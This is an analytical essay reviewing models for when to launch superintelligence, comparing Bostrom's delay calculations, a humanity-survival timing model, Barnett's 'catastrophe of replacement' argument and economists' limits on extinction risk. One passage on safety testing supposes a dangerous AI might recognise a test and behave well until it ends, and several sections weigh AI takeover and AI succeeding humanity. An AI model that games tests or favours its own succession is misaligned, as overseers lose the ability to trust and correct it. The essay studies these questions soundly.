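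The next version measures outcomes in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by how good they are to live. If life after launch is twice as good as life now, the threshold for launching at once rises to a risk of 24.7 percent. Immediate launch is therefore best at a risk of 20 percent, and at a starting risk of 50 percent the best delay shrinks to 6.7 years. The quality gain also reverses the effect of discounting. Impatient people protect the years they already have, which favors delay, but when launch would make every year better, they also dislike waiting for the improvement. At a starting risk of 50 percent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7 if quality doubles, but lengthens it from 10.4 years to 12.5 if quality stays the same.

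Even a wonderful future would not justify launching at any risk, because waiting improves people's chances of reaching it. If the risk started at 50 percent and life after launch were ten times as good as now, the best delay would be 4.1 years. If life after launch were infinitely good, the best delay would still be 3.6 years.

Apart from discounting, all these versions treat the thousandth year of a life as worth as much as the fortieth. Most people don't seem to value life that way, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this with a standard utility function in which the value of *x* discounted QALYs is proportional to *x* to the power 1 − γ, where a higher γ means more caution. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. At that value, a person would bet all their QALYs only if the chance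 of doubling them were at least about 60 percent. The launch is the same kind of bet, so people should want better odds, and the best delay in the 20 percent case goes back to about a year.

The table shows the results so far for 10 percent progress a year. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Version | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Risk at launch (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
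| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| Later life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

The estimates of γ presumably come from people thinking about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether they would hold for lifespans of centuries. This may not matter much, since at 0.35, the cautious end of Bostrom's range, the delays are 1.9 and 9.0 years.

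### A pause once the system exists

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once the system exists, because researchers can then study it in a confined setting and get its help with their work. He expects progress to slow as they run out of easier problems.

In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system arrives, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. (These scenarios keep the discounting, the doubled quality of life and the diminishing value of extra years.)

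Suppose the risk today is 50 percent, the system will exist in five years, and safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year until then. The risk is about 30 percent when the system arrives. It falls to 21 percent in under four months and to 15 percent a year after that. The best pause ends at that point, about 1.3 years after the system arrives. If the risk today were 20 percent instead, the best pause would be 3.6 months.

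Many of the pauses in Bostrom's results are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, because progress slows at those points. Slower progress raises the threshold for acceptable risk, so a risk that was worth reducing the day before can suddenly be worth taking.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker also choose how soon the system exists. In the example with a 50 percent risk, it would be best to have the system immediately and then pause for about four years. If the risk starts at 20 percent, it would still be best to have it immediately, but the pause would be 1.3 years. At 80 percent, getting the system sooner no longer helps. Bostrom sums up the general advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Häggström describes the paper as mostly in favour of rushing towards superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent. His description fits Bostrom's conclusions about the years before the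 system exists, but it leaves out the pause.

I find the case for a late pause more convincing than the case for hurrying towards it. Researchers very plausibly learn more from the actual system than from its predecessors. But Bostrom assumes that the burst would be just as large if developers had skipped the five years before it. If researchers need those years to develop the methods they would use on the finished system, skipping them would make the burst smaller. Bostrom also chose the burst sizes as illustrations and did not measure them.

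Hurrying also makes sense only if the pause happens, and companies that have raced to build a system first may not be able to stop. In the example with a 50 percent risk, a developer who hurried and then launched without pausing would take the full risk.

### If death rates change before launch

The harm done by waiting depends on how many people die in the meantime, and the death rate could change around the time the system arrives. Near-superintelligent AI might help someone make a new bioweapon or contribute to a major war. In the example above, even doubling the death rate during the pause leaves the best pause unchanged, at 1.3 years if the starting risk is 50 percent and 3.6 months if it is 20 percent. The effect is larger in other scenarios. If the system existed today, the starting risk were 80 percent and progress after the burst were only 5 percent a year, doubling the death rate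 would shorten the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6.

Better medicine, by contrast, lengthens the best pause. If ordinary medical progress has already cut the mortality hazard to 1/1,400 by the time the system exists, the best pause in the example with a 50 percent risk grows from 1.3 years to 6.1. People would still want to launch eventually, even with so few of them dying, because Bostrom assumes that life afterwards is twice as good and that they are impatient for it. Some delays become very long if the discount rate is 1.5 percent instead of 3. For example, if the system existed today with a risk of 80 percent and safety progress were slow after the burst, the best pause would be almost 34 years.

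People might reasonably choose a long delay even before the medicine exists. If they became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could expect to survive the wait. Bostrom gives the example of a launch in 50 years, which would expose them to no more risk of death than waiting less than 10 years does now.

One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it could change the answer by decades. That seems right to me. The scenarios show what would follow from better medicine, but anyone deciding today has to assign it some probability, which is effectively zero in the main results.

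### Letting tests decide

The versions so far also assume that people know how large the risk is. In the last version, people don't know the initial risk, which is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work reduces the risk by another fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 30 percent risk fails 30 percent of the time.

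The average of the seven risks is 50 percent before any safety work and has fallen to 40 percent by the time of the first test. If the system passes, the more dangerous possibilities become less likely and the average drops to about 24 percent, while a failure raises it to about 64 percent.

With results like these, fixing a launch date in advance no longer makes sense, so Bostrom computes the best policy for deciding whether to launch or keep working after each possible series of results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Testing makes people better off in both scenarios because they can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it doesn't.

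These gains are small, 3 to 4 percent in expected value, partly because Bostrom assumes rather weak tests. They can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. He also assumes, more generously, that no dangerous system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. If systems could do that, passing a test would be much weaker evidence of safety. Bostrom also points out that testing is only useful if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

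### Would the launch date keep receding?

A reader of Bostrom's post worried that the model would postpone the launch for ever. If the best delay is three years now, it would still be three years a year later, because the people then alive would also have 40 years left on average. The same would happen every year after that.

In the basic model, recalculating later doesn't change the best launch date. The average remaining lifespan may stay the same, but the risk will have fallen. The rule is to launch once the risk reaches 18.6 percent, whenever the calculation is done. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years. After five years of work the risk is down to 29.5 percent, and a new calculation gives a delay of 4.4 years, for the same total of 9.4.

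The worry returns if the threshold itself keeps falling, as it would if people started living longer. People with 80 years left instead of 40 would lose less by waiting, so the threshold would drop from 18.6 to 10 percent. It would be lower still for a generation with even longer lives. Faster safety research would also lower the threshold. If people were about to launch at 18.6 percent and progress suddenly sped up from 10 to 50 percent a year, the threshold would fall to 3.4 percent and it would be worth waiting another two and a half years. In both cases, people would have a good reason to postpone the launch. It would be more worrying if researchers kept expecting a breakthrough that never came, because each new forecast would justify another delay.

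A milder form of the same worry arises when extra years have diminishing value. Someone who starts at a risk of 50 percent plans to launch after 8.4 years, when the risk will be 20.6 percent. If they then recalculate, counting only the years from that day on, they will want to wait more than another year. The original calculation included the 8.4 good years they would have had even if the launch failed. The new one ignores those years, so failure looks worse. The extra delays get shorter as the risk falls, and at 10 percent the next one is only about a day. They would eventually launch, but about seven years later than planned. They can avoid this by continuing to count the years they have already had.

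Bostrom is more concerned about human weakness. People often care far more about today than about tomorrow, so decision-makers could put off the launch each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of the cold water. Repeated delays could happen even if nobody wavered. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, they may always prefer to wait a few decades, and by then similar people will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but the danger is greater if a single company or an international body controls the timing.

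### Which assumptions matter most

Two readers of Bostrom's post called the 1,400 years arbitrary, and one of them thought that a figure of a million or a billion years would have favoured an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. The formula shows otherwise. These are the results for other lifespans, using the basic model with 10 percent progress a year:

| Years left after launch | Launch-or-never limit | Launch threshold | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% |
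|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 6.4% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 80 | 50% | 9.6% | 7.0 years | 15.7 years |
| 140 | 71% | 13.7% | 3.6 years | 12.3 years |
| 1,400 | 97% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 19.2% | 5 months | 9.1 years |

Raising the figure from 1,400 years to a million hardly changes the best date, but lowering it to 60 changes the date by about ten years. So the exact figure isn't important, as long as superintelligence can stop or reverse ageing. If it can only cure diseases, the case for an early launch is much weaker.

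Bostrom told a reader that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. The death rate of young adults in rich countries is well known, but nobody knows whether medicine could give an 85-year-old the same death rate, or how soon it could do so for billions of people. The 1,400-year figure also assumes that no later disaster adds to the death rate. An additional 0.1 percent annual chance of dying in one would cut the figure to about 580 years, though this would lower the threshold only to 17.9 percent.

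New treatments would also take time to reach everyone, but in the model, death rates fall on the day of the launch. If they took ten years to fall, the average person's prize would shrink to about 1,100 years, because some people would die during the rollout. The threshold would stay at about 18.5 percent, because the ten-year wait would be the same whenever the launch happened.

The mortality hazard before launch has received less attention, but I think it is the bigger problem. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of living people die each year, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year. The actual number is 63 million, or about 0.8 percent. His constant hazard gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it puts too many of the deaths in the near future. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. The model therefore overstates deaths during a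 short delay by a factor of about three.

Using the actual death rate in the basic model lowers the threshold from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent and lengthens the best delay for a starting risk of 20 percent from 8 months to about 11 years. The true delay would be slightly shorter, because the death rate rises as today's population ages. The correction matters less if people are impatient and expect much better lives. In the version with 3 percent discounting and doubled quality, the threshold falls from 24.7 percent to about 15.6 percent, so the best delay for a 20 percent risk is a little over two years instead of zero. In both versions, Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually short depends partly on an assumption that makes waiting look worse than it is.

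The model also assumes that every failed launch kills everyone, but failures could be milder or worse. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some or all people alive, in which case people could accept a higher chance of such goals than the thresholds suggest. Several readers pointed out that AI could lead to lives worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used it to enslave everyone else. Bostrom doesn't include that possibility, and including it would lower the acceptable risk.

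That leaves the size of the risk and the rate at which safety work reduces it. Forecasts of the risk exist, though they range from a few percent to near certainty. There is much less evidence about the rate, because researchers can count the problems they have solved but can't observe how much each solution lowers the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Bostrom also assumes that enough work could bring the risk as close to zero as anyone likes. If research could never remove 10 percentage points of the risk, waiting would achieve less. In the basic model with 10 percent progress on the rest, the threshold would then rise to about 27 percent.

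## Finding the best launch date when all future generations count

A failed launch destroys far more if we also count everyone who would have lived afterwards. Delay loses more too, because stars burn out whether or not anyone uses their energy, so a civilisation that spreads into space later has less energy left to use. Bostrom (2003) weighed these losses against each other in *Astronomical Waste*, more than twenty years before he worked out launch dates for people alive today.

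### The price of a second

The Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom estimates that if 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling them would mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives. If the stars instead powered computers running simulated human minds, he puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second. His argument depends on the numbers being huge, not on their exact values.

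Bostrom argues that the total view favors making technology as safe as possible over developing it as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices could realistically move the settlement of space by years or decades. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same. A year's delay loses a billionth of the total value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose.

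The best delay depends on how quickly the launch becomes safer, and it can be far shorter than 10 million years. If the catastrophe probability starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime, the best delay is about 160 years. By then the risk is about one in 100 million, and the expected benefit of another year of work is smaller than the loss from launching a year later.

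(The paper's title now causes some confusion. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, writers often use the phrase for what extinction would cost, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

### What the 2003 paper says about people alive now

Bostrom also asked what follows if our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space settlement, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He considered this roughly as bad as world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

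But some of today's people might live that long, if medicine learned to stop ageing. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1 percent. With perhaps billions of years of life at stake, even 1 percent could matter more than the 40 years. Someone who cares about existing people therefore wants humanity to survive, but also wants those people to live long enough to see the result, which is a reason for speed. Bostrom wrote that when speed and safety conflict, a total utilitarian should always choose safety, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

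Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a short section headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, the reason is that people alive now will probably die within a century unless advanced technology saves them. The guide adds that they should become more careful again once they have a reasonable chance of living very long lives, because they would then have much more to lose.

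Häggström finds the 2026 paper's focus on existing people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. But Bostrom had already described the basic trade-off in 2003, and the newer paper mostly adds numbers to it. Häggström's other complaint is harder to answer. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for future work, and Häggström points out that misaligned superintelligence might arrive before Bostrom does it.

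### A timing model for humanity's survival

In a footnote, Bostrom mentions an earlier, simple impersonal model, which he credits to Binder (2021). It leaves out individual deaths and defines the best launch date as the one that gives humanity the best chance of reaching a good future.

While humanity waits, it faces a background extinction hazard, *s*. This is the yearly chance that something other than the launch, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, ends human history. A successful launch removes that danger, and a failed one kills everyone. If the catastrophe probability falls steadily from p₀ at the continuous rate r, the chance of reaching the good future by launching at time t is

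V(t) = e^(−st) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

The first factor is the chance that humanity is still there at time t, and the second is the chance that the launch then succeeds. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and safety work reduces it by 10 percent a year, so that r is about 0.105. Over the next year, that work adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success. If *s* is 0.1 percent, waiting costs only about 0.08 points, because humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of losing an 80 percent chance of success. Waiting is clearly worth it, until the risk has fallen so far that the gain only equals the cost. Setting the derivative of V(t) to zero gives the launch threshold and the best delay:

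p\* = s/(s + r)

t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(s + r)/s]

The table shows the results for 10 percent progress a year. The last column assumes a starting risk of 20 percent and a launch on the best date. Launching today would give humanity an 80 percent chance in every row.

| Background extinction hazard per year | Chance of extinction over a century of waiting | Launch threshold | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Chance of reaching the good future |
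|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.09% | 51 years | 59 years | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years | 96.2% |
| 0.7% | 50% | 6.2% | 11 years | 20 years | 86.8% |
| 1% | 63% | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years | 84.4% |
| 2.5% | 92% | 19.2% | 5 months | 9 years | 80.0% |

As long as *s* stays above some positive minimum, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the AI is, because waiting forever makes extinction certain. The delay should also have a limit, however fast safety research moves. If *s* is 1 percent a year and the starting risk from AI is 20 percent, humanity should wait no more than about 22 years. Over that time, the background danger alone has a 20 percent chance of ending humanity, so even a perfectly safe launch at the end would be no better than launching today.

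A government or company may worry more about its own survival than humanity's. A state that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would accept a launch risk of up to 8.7 percent, even if the yearly hazard for humanity was only 0.1 percent and the best threshold was 0.9 percent. Sharing a safety technique could then backfire, because if it lowered the risk to 8 percent, the state might launch immediately, when a more careful developer would otherwise have launched first at a much lower risk.

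The model also assumes that a good future is worth as much in 50 years as it is today. Discounting at 3 percent a year has the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to *s*. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, this raises the threshold from 0.9 to almost 23 percent, so an immediate launch is best when the starting risk is 20 percent. Someone who counts future people but discounts at the rates economists often use can therefore be just as impatient as someone who ignores them.

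### Where the two ways of counting agree

For people alive today, the launch threshold was (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are a person's yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch. If m₁ is practically zero, the threshold becomes m₀/(m₀ + r). This is the same as the formula for humanity, except that a person's yearly risk of death replaces the yearly risk of extinction.

The two views therefore give almost the same launch date when the yearly risk of individual death is close to the yearly risk of extinction. If both are 2.5 percent, Bostrom's figure for individual deaths, the best delay from a starting risk of 20 percent is 8 months for the living and 5 months for humanity. But only about 0.8 percent of living people die each year, which raises the best delay for the living to about 11 years. An extinction hazard of 0.7 percent gives the same delay for humanity. The two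 dates can therefore match at an extinction hazard well below 2.5 percent, though 0.7 percent a year still means even odds of extinction within a century.

At a hazard of 0.1 percent, people who count only the living and people who also count future generations would both wait about 11 years, provided safety research raises humanity's chance of a good future from 80 to almost 93 percent in that time. The first group would then launch, while the second would wait another 18 years to raise the chance to 96 percent. At the 2025 rate, about 1.1 billion people would die in those 18 years. Whether the extra 3.5 percentage points are worth that many lives is an ethical question.

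The views also differ over which failures count as catastrophes. Bostrom notes that his catastrophe probability could be read more generally as the expected share of people the launch would kill. For the living, a launch certain to kill a fifth of humanity is then as bad as one with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. For future generations the two are very different, because the first leaves 6.6 billion people to carry on and the second may leave nobody.

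### How dangerous is the wait?

The best delay could be anywhere from months to half a century, depending on the value of *s*, which nobody knows. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks, and to raise it otherwise. In the timing model, the speed of safety progress matters too. McAleese also warns that the risk from AI could grow during a delay, for example because of a war or because AI developers could suddenly use faster chips that had accumulated in the meantime.

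The highest values in the table are hard to believe, given that humanity has already survived 81 years with nuclear weapons. If the yearly hazard had been 2.5 percent, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 13 percent, compared with 57 percent at a hazard of 0.7 percent. This is weak evidence, because only survivors can do this calculation. The hazard could also rise as biotechnology improves.

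Some people have argued that the other dangers are large enough to justify hurrying. *Differential technological development* describes a simple model that one of them tried, using a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The model suggested that getting advanced AI sooner could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks. But the respondents were guessing about AI that seemed distant at the time, so their answers are weak evidence about how much another year of safety work would achieve now.

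Another argument starts from the fact that we can detect about 10²² stars but no sign that anybody has colonised space. Some step between a lifeless planet and a visible civilisation must therefore be extremely hard. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei suggests that this step may still lie ahead of us. If it does, dangers other than an AI takeover would probably be worse than we think, especially any that come before superintelligence. A takeover is probably not the hard step, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as the civilisation it replaced. But the hard step could just as well be the origin of life, which is behind us. One participant in the discussion argued that this is more likely, because the known risks don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation.

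### If AI systems outlive us

The model gives a failed launch a value of zero, as if nothing good would ever happen on Earth again. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, thinks this is reasonable for an asteroid but not for AI. A large enough asteroid might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that had killed everyone would presumably go on running, and they could build their own civilisation and spread through space. Their victims would be the eight billion people alive at the time. The 10²³ or more lives that Bostrom hoped for could still be lived, but by AIs. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement".

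If that is right, someone who counts all good lives equally can use future generations as a reason for delay only if they also believe that a future run by AI successors would be worth much less than one with humans in it. Not everyone believes this. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), proposals to let AI succeed humanity have gradually gained momentum, although some supporters explicitly oppose harming people.

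Barnett regards the killing of everyone alive as a terrible outcome, but wants to weigh it against what AI could do for the same people. By this standard, a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would clearly be worthwhile, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not. (Barnett says that nearly a billion people would die in those ten years. At the 2025 rate it would be 630 million.)

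The timing model can take account of this. Let *v* be the value of the AI successors' future as a fraction of the value of a good human future. It is 0 if their future is worthless, 1 if it is just as good as ours and negative if it is worse than nothing. The launch threshold becomes

p\* = s/[(s + r)(1 − v)]

With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, a starting risk of 20 percent and 10 percent progress a year, this gives:

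| Value of the AI successors' future (*v*) | Launch threshold | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5% | 36 years |
| 0 | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 22 years |
| 0.9 | 9.4% | 7 years |
| Above 0.95 | Over 20% | None |

The total view therefore favours some delay unless the successors' future would be almost as good as ours. If it were half as good, the best delay would still be 22 years. A higher background hazard makes Barnett's position easier to defend. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, an immediate launch is best if *v* is above about 0.57.

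Many people expect *v* to be low because they doubt that AI systems would be conscious. Bostrom described the possible result as "a Disneyland without children", a world of marvels with nobody to enjoy them. Barnett considers this objection confused because it assumes, without justification, that biological brains have some special quality that sophisticated computers would lack. But the argument for delay doesn't require certainty that AI systems would lack experiences. If they had a 50 percent chance of being conscious, and their future would be as good as ours if they were conscious, *v* would be 0.5.

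The successors could also be conscious and still not care about making good lives. This seems the better objection, because Barnett's argument concerns AI systems that have just killed eight billion people. Barnett points out that current models behave ethically in the vast majority of their conversations, and takes this as evidence that AI will probably turn out well. But if AI causes extinction, that good behaviour didn't last, and it would be surprising if the systems responsible cared as much about the welfare of other minds as humans do.

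*v* could be above 1, because digital minds might be happier than humans and need fewer resources. In that case, the total view seems to imply that we should let them replace us. *Eigenism* (2026) tries to avoid this conclusion by counting only "connected" wellbeing, so that a huge number of near-identical contented minds adds relatively little. This gives up the total view's equal treatment of everyone's wellbeing. People who find replacement abhorrent may accept that, but they can't also use the total view's astronomical numbers without explaining why those still count.

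Barnett also argues that a delay that merely postponed an inevitable handover to AI would make no difference in the very long run, so anyone who defends delay has to show that its effects would be permanent and predictable. In the timing model, delay does have a permanent effect, because it changes the chance that people survive the launch. The remaining factual question is whether delay makes the launch safer. Barnett thinks it would not, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through widespread use rather than through pauses. If so, r is zero, the threshold is 100 percent and everyone should want to launch at once, whatever they think of AI lives. The comparison works well for AI whose mistakes people can survive and correct, but it is much less convincing for a system that could kill everyone the first time it failed.

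### Does faster progress bring the end closer?

Launching early might also give later generations better lives, because every later improvement would come sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord examines this idea in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), where he imagines a burst of progress that puts science, technology, institutions and morality a year ahead of where they would have been. If life keeps getting better, people at almost every later date would then be better off.

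Whether this makes the future better as a whole depends on what ends humanity. Suppose a year of life for everyone is worth 10 today and will be worth 1,000 in humanity's final year. If the end comes on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out, being a year ahead means skipping a year worth 10 and gaining another worth 1,000. But progress might itself lead to the end, perhaps through a weapon that destroys civilisation soon after its invention. The end would then also come a year earlier, so humanity would skip the year worth 10 and gain nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. You reach the best songs sooner, but you hear one fewer good song overall.

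Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely. He argues that historical evidence about how much progress has improved people's lives can't show whether progress is good overall, because progress may also have been shortening humanity's future, but he doesn't conclude that progress is bad. Economists have tended to miss this because their models often let progress continue for ever, which leaves no end for it to bring forward. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he gives a more general framework in which the value of the future is the area under a curve showing how well humanity is doing at each moment. Reducing existential risk makes the curve likely to continue for longer, whereas advancing progress shifts it to the left.

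*Astronomical Waste* assumes the first kind of end when it estimates the loss from delay, since the stars burn down regardless of how fast we progress. The hazard *s* in the timing model also builds up with each calendar year. That makes sense if a pause stops only AI while biotechnology continues. But if new inventions are the main danger, and slower AI also slows work on dangerous viruses, *s* would be lower during a pause and the best delay would be longer. Ord suggests speeding up moral and institutional progress in particular, and perhaps delaying science and technology.

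### How long and how good will the future be?

The exchange rate of 10 million years of delay for one percentage point of risk depends on a future that lasts about a billion years. If humanity instead faced a 20 percent chance of extinction every century, forever, it could expect to last only about 500 years, less than the 1,400 years that Bostrom imagines for a single person after a successful launch. Cutting today's risk by one point would then be worth a delay of about five years.

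A high level of risk doesn't necessarily make reducing it especially important, according to a summary of the paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, because danger that continues also shortens the future we would be saving. Reducing the risk now is overwhelmingly valuable only if humanity is passing through a temporary time of perils, after which most of the danger will be gone and life will quickly get better. Aligned superintelligence might well end such a period by preventing wars and countering new weapons. The impersonal case for a long delay therefore relies on the AI being extremely protective if it works, as well as extremely dangerous if it doesn't.

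Barnett doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a policy over such long periods. Housing experts disagree about what a new rule will do in twenty years, and nobody would accept a devastating war because of its supposed benefits over the next billion years. This is a good reason to ignore most claims about the far future. Extinction is an exception, because we can be confident that its effects will last even if we know nothing about the people who would otherwise have lived, though we still have to guess whether their lives would have been good.

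Bostrom calls it a weak assumption that future lives would be worth living. Most people think that even today's lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to colonise galaxies could surely provide at least tolerable conditions for its members. But the people or machines in charge might choose not to. They might not care about the welfare of those they rule, or might create huge numbers of suffering minds because these were useful to them.

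Such futures strengthen the case for waiting if safety work can prevent them. If a failed launch led to a future ten times as bad as a good one is good (*v* = −10), the best delay would rise from 29 years to about 52.

A launch could go exactly as its developers planned and still lead to a terrible future, for example if a dictator controlled an obedient AI. If more research wouldn't make that less likely, the danger lowers the value of every launch date by the same proportion, so the best date doesn't change. But if the average outcome of a working launch is worse than extinction, no launch date is good enough. If the bad futures are as bad as the good ones are good, this happens when more than half of working launches lead to bad futures. If they are ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9 percent.

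## Setting a limit on risk and a budget for safety

The launch-date models include an assumed rate at which safety work lowers the risk, but not the cost of that work. They also cover mainly lives, although AI could make people much richer as well as healthier. Economists have tried to fill both gaps by asking how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for AI's benefits, and how much they should pay to reduce it.

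### Trading extinction risk for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone and can switch on an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year. Each year of use also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone, which Jones sets at 1 or 2 percent for illustration. The planner chooses only how many years to run the AI, and if humanity survives, people keep their higher living standard permanently.

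The answer depends on what a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption, meaning the goods and services a person uses. In the United States, a year of life is typically valued at around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000, so the ratio is about 6. At a 1 percent risk, another year of AI therefore makes people 10 percent richer and costs them the equivalent of 6 percent of their consumption, so the planner should run it. At a 2 percent risk, the cost rises to 12 percent, and the planner should never switch it on.

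As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. At a 1 percent risk, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the cost of continuing then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. (Bostrom's γ of 0.26 described the diminishing value of extra years of life, so the two numbers aren't comparable.)

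| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The number of people counted makes no difference to these limits. People alive now and people born later would all benefit from the growth and all lose out if the world ended, so including future generations multiplies the gain and the loss by the same amount. This holds only because the economy in this model never grows without AI. If later generations would become rich anyway, they would have less to gain from taking the risk.

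### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth. Without AI, consumption rises by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may also halve. The planner faces a single risk of extinction, when the AI is switched on. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

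| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When the curvature parameter γ is 2, making people infinitely rich raises the limit on risk from 4.9 percent to only 7.1 percent, while doubling their lifespans raises it to 29 percent. When γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good a year of life can be, no matter how much a person consumes. On Jones's scale, with γ at 2, a year of average American life today scores 6 and the ceiling is 7. Infinite wealth would make each year only a sixth better, and ordinary economic growth would eventually provide most of that improvement.

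This ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, so halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more, even without growth. That alone justifies a risk of 25 percent. Longer lives also help explain Bostrom's launch-or-never limit of 97 percent, since he assumed far longer lives than Jones did and no discounting.

When the planner gives later generations more weight by using a lower discount rate, the limit falls if AI brings only wealth but rises if AI also halves the death rate. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, it falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent in the first case and rises from 30.4 percent to 91.2 percent in the second. It rises because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. With almost no discounting, this makes the future about 11 times as valuable.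 In a simpler version, Jones assumes that the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the population, and the limit is 50 percent.

Both figures assume that lifespans will never increase unless the planner takes this gamble, so they don't show that people who care about the far future should accept even odds of extinction. In the simpler version, if safer methods could double lifespans a century later, a planner who didn't discount would lose almost nothing by waiting, and the acceptable risk would fall close to zero. Jones says that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk further, and that his calculations apply from then on.

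He also notes that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. People who think extinction is worse would want a stricter limit on risk.

### A much stricter limit

The limits fall sharply in *The Economics of p(doom)* by Growiec and Prettner (2026), where "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction. They compare growth of 30 percent a year with AI to 1.75 percent without it. For a planner with a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and a discount rate of 3 percent, AI is worth building only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. The limit would be 45 percent at a curvature of 1 and about 0.001 percent at a curvature of 2. With a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 0.2 percent, which gives the future more weight, the limit is 0.08 percent.

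The same planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, everything after that date carries only about 0.28 percent of the whole future's weight. An undiscounted total view would never allow this trade, so the strict limit on immediate risk doesn't come from concern for distant generations.

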